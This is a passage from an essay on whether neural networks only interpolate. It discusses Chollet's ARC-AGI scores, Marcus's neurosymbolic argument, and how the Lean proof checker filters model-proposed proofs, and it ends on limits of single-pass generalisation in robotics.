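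Chollet cannot easily use this defence anyway. The textbook argues that almost everything new is a recombination of a few familiar elements, and that ordinary deep learning models cannot recombine these elements on the spot.

Another possibility is that the network only interpolates but the system around it does more than that. Chollet now distinguishes models that answer directly from those that search through possible solutions or adjust their weights while working on a problem. The main evidence comes from ARC-AGI, Chollet's own set of visual puzzles, each with a rule the solver must work out from a few examples. Between 2019 and 2025, language models that answered directly were scaled up about 50,000-fold, but their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76% in late 2024, and 88% with far more computation.

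Marcus instead argues for combining networks with software that follows explicit rules. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he compares language models to multiplication tables, which are of little use beyond their last entry, though he grants that the models generalise to a modest degree. Lean, which checks proofs, is an example of rule-following software. A model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but Lean accepts only arguments that pass its check, as the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) explains.

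The checker helped, but it can only reject bad steps, not suggest good ones. Blind guessing would practically never produce a valid proof of this length, so the proposals from Claude and Alpöge must have been good often enough for the search to succeed. Each pass through the network may still interpolate in some sense, but we could infer little from that about what a system can do when it makes many passes and discards the failures.

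A narrower claim is that a trained network that answers in a single pass is unreliable when something relevant, such as the rotation axis or camera position, goes beyond its training range, unless its design or experience with other objects covers the change. This claim can be tested without circular reasoning, and much of the evidence from images and robots supports it. The proof doesn't count against it, because a robot looking through a moved camera has no equivalent of Lean to reject a bad movement before the arm carries it out. Understanding AI also cautions that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.
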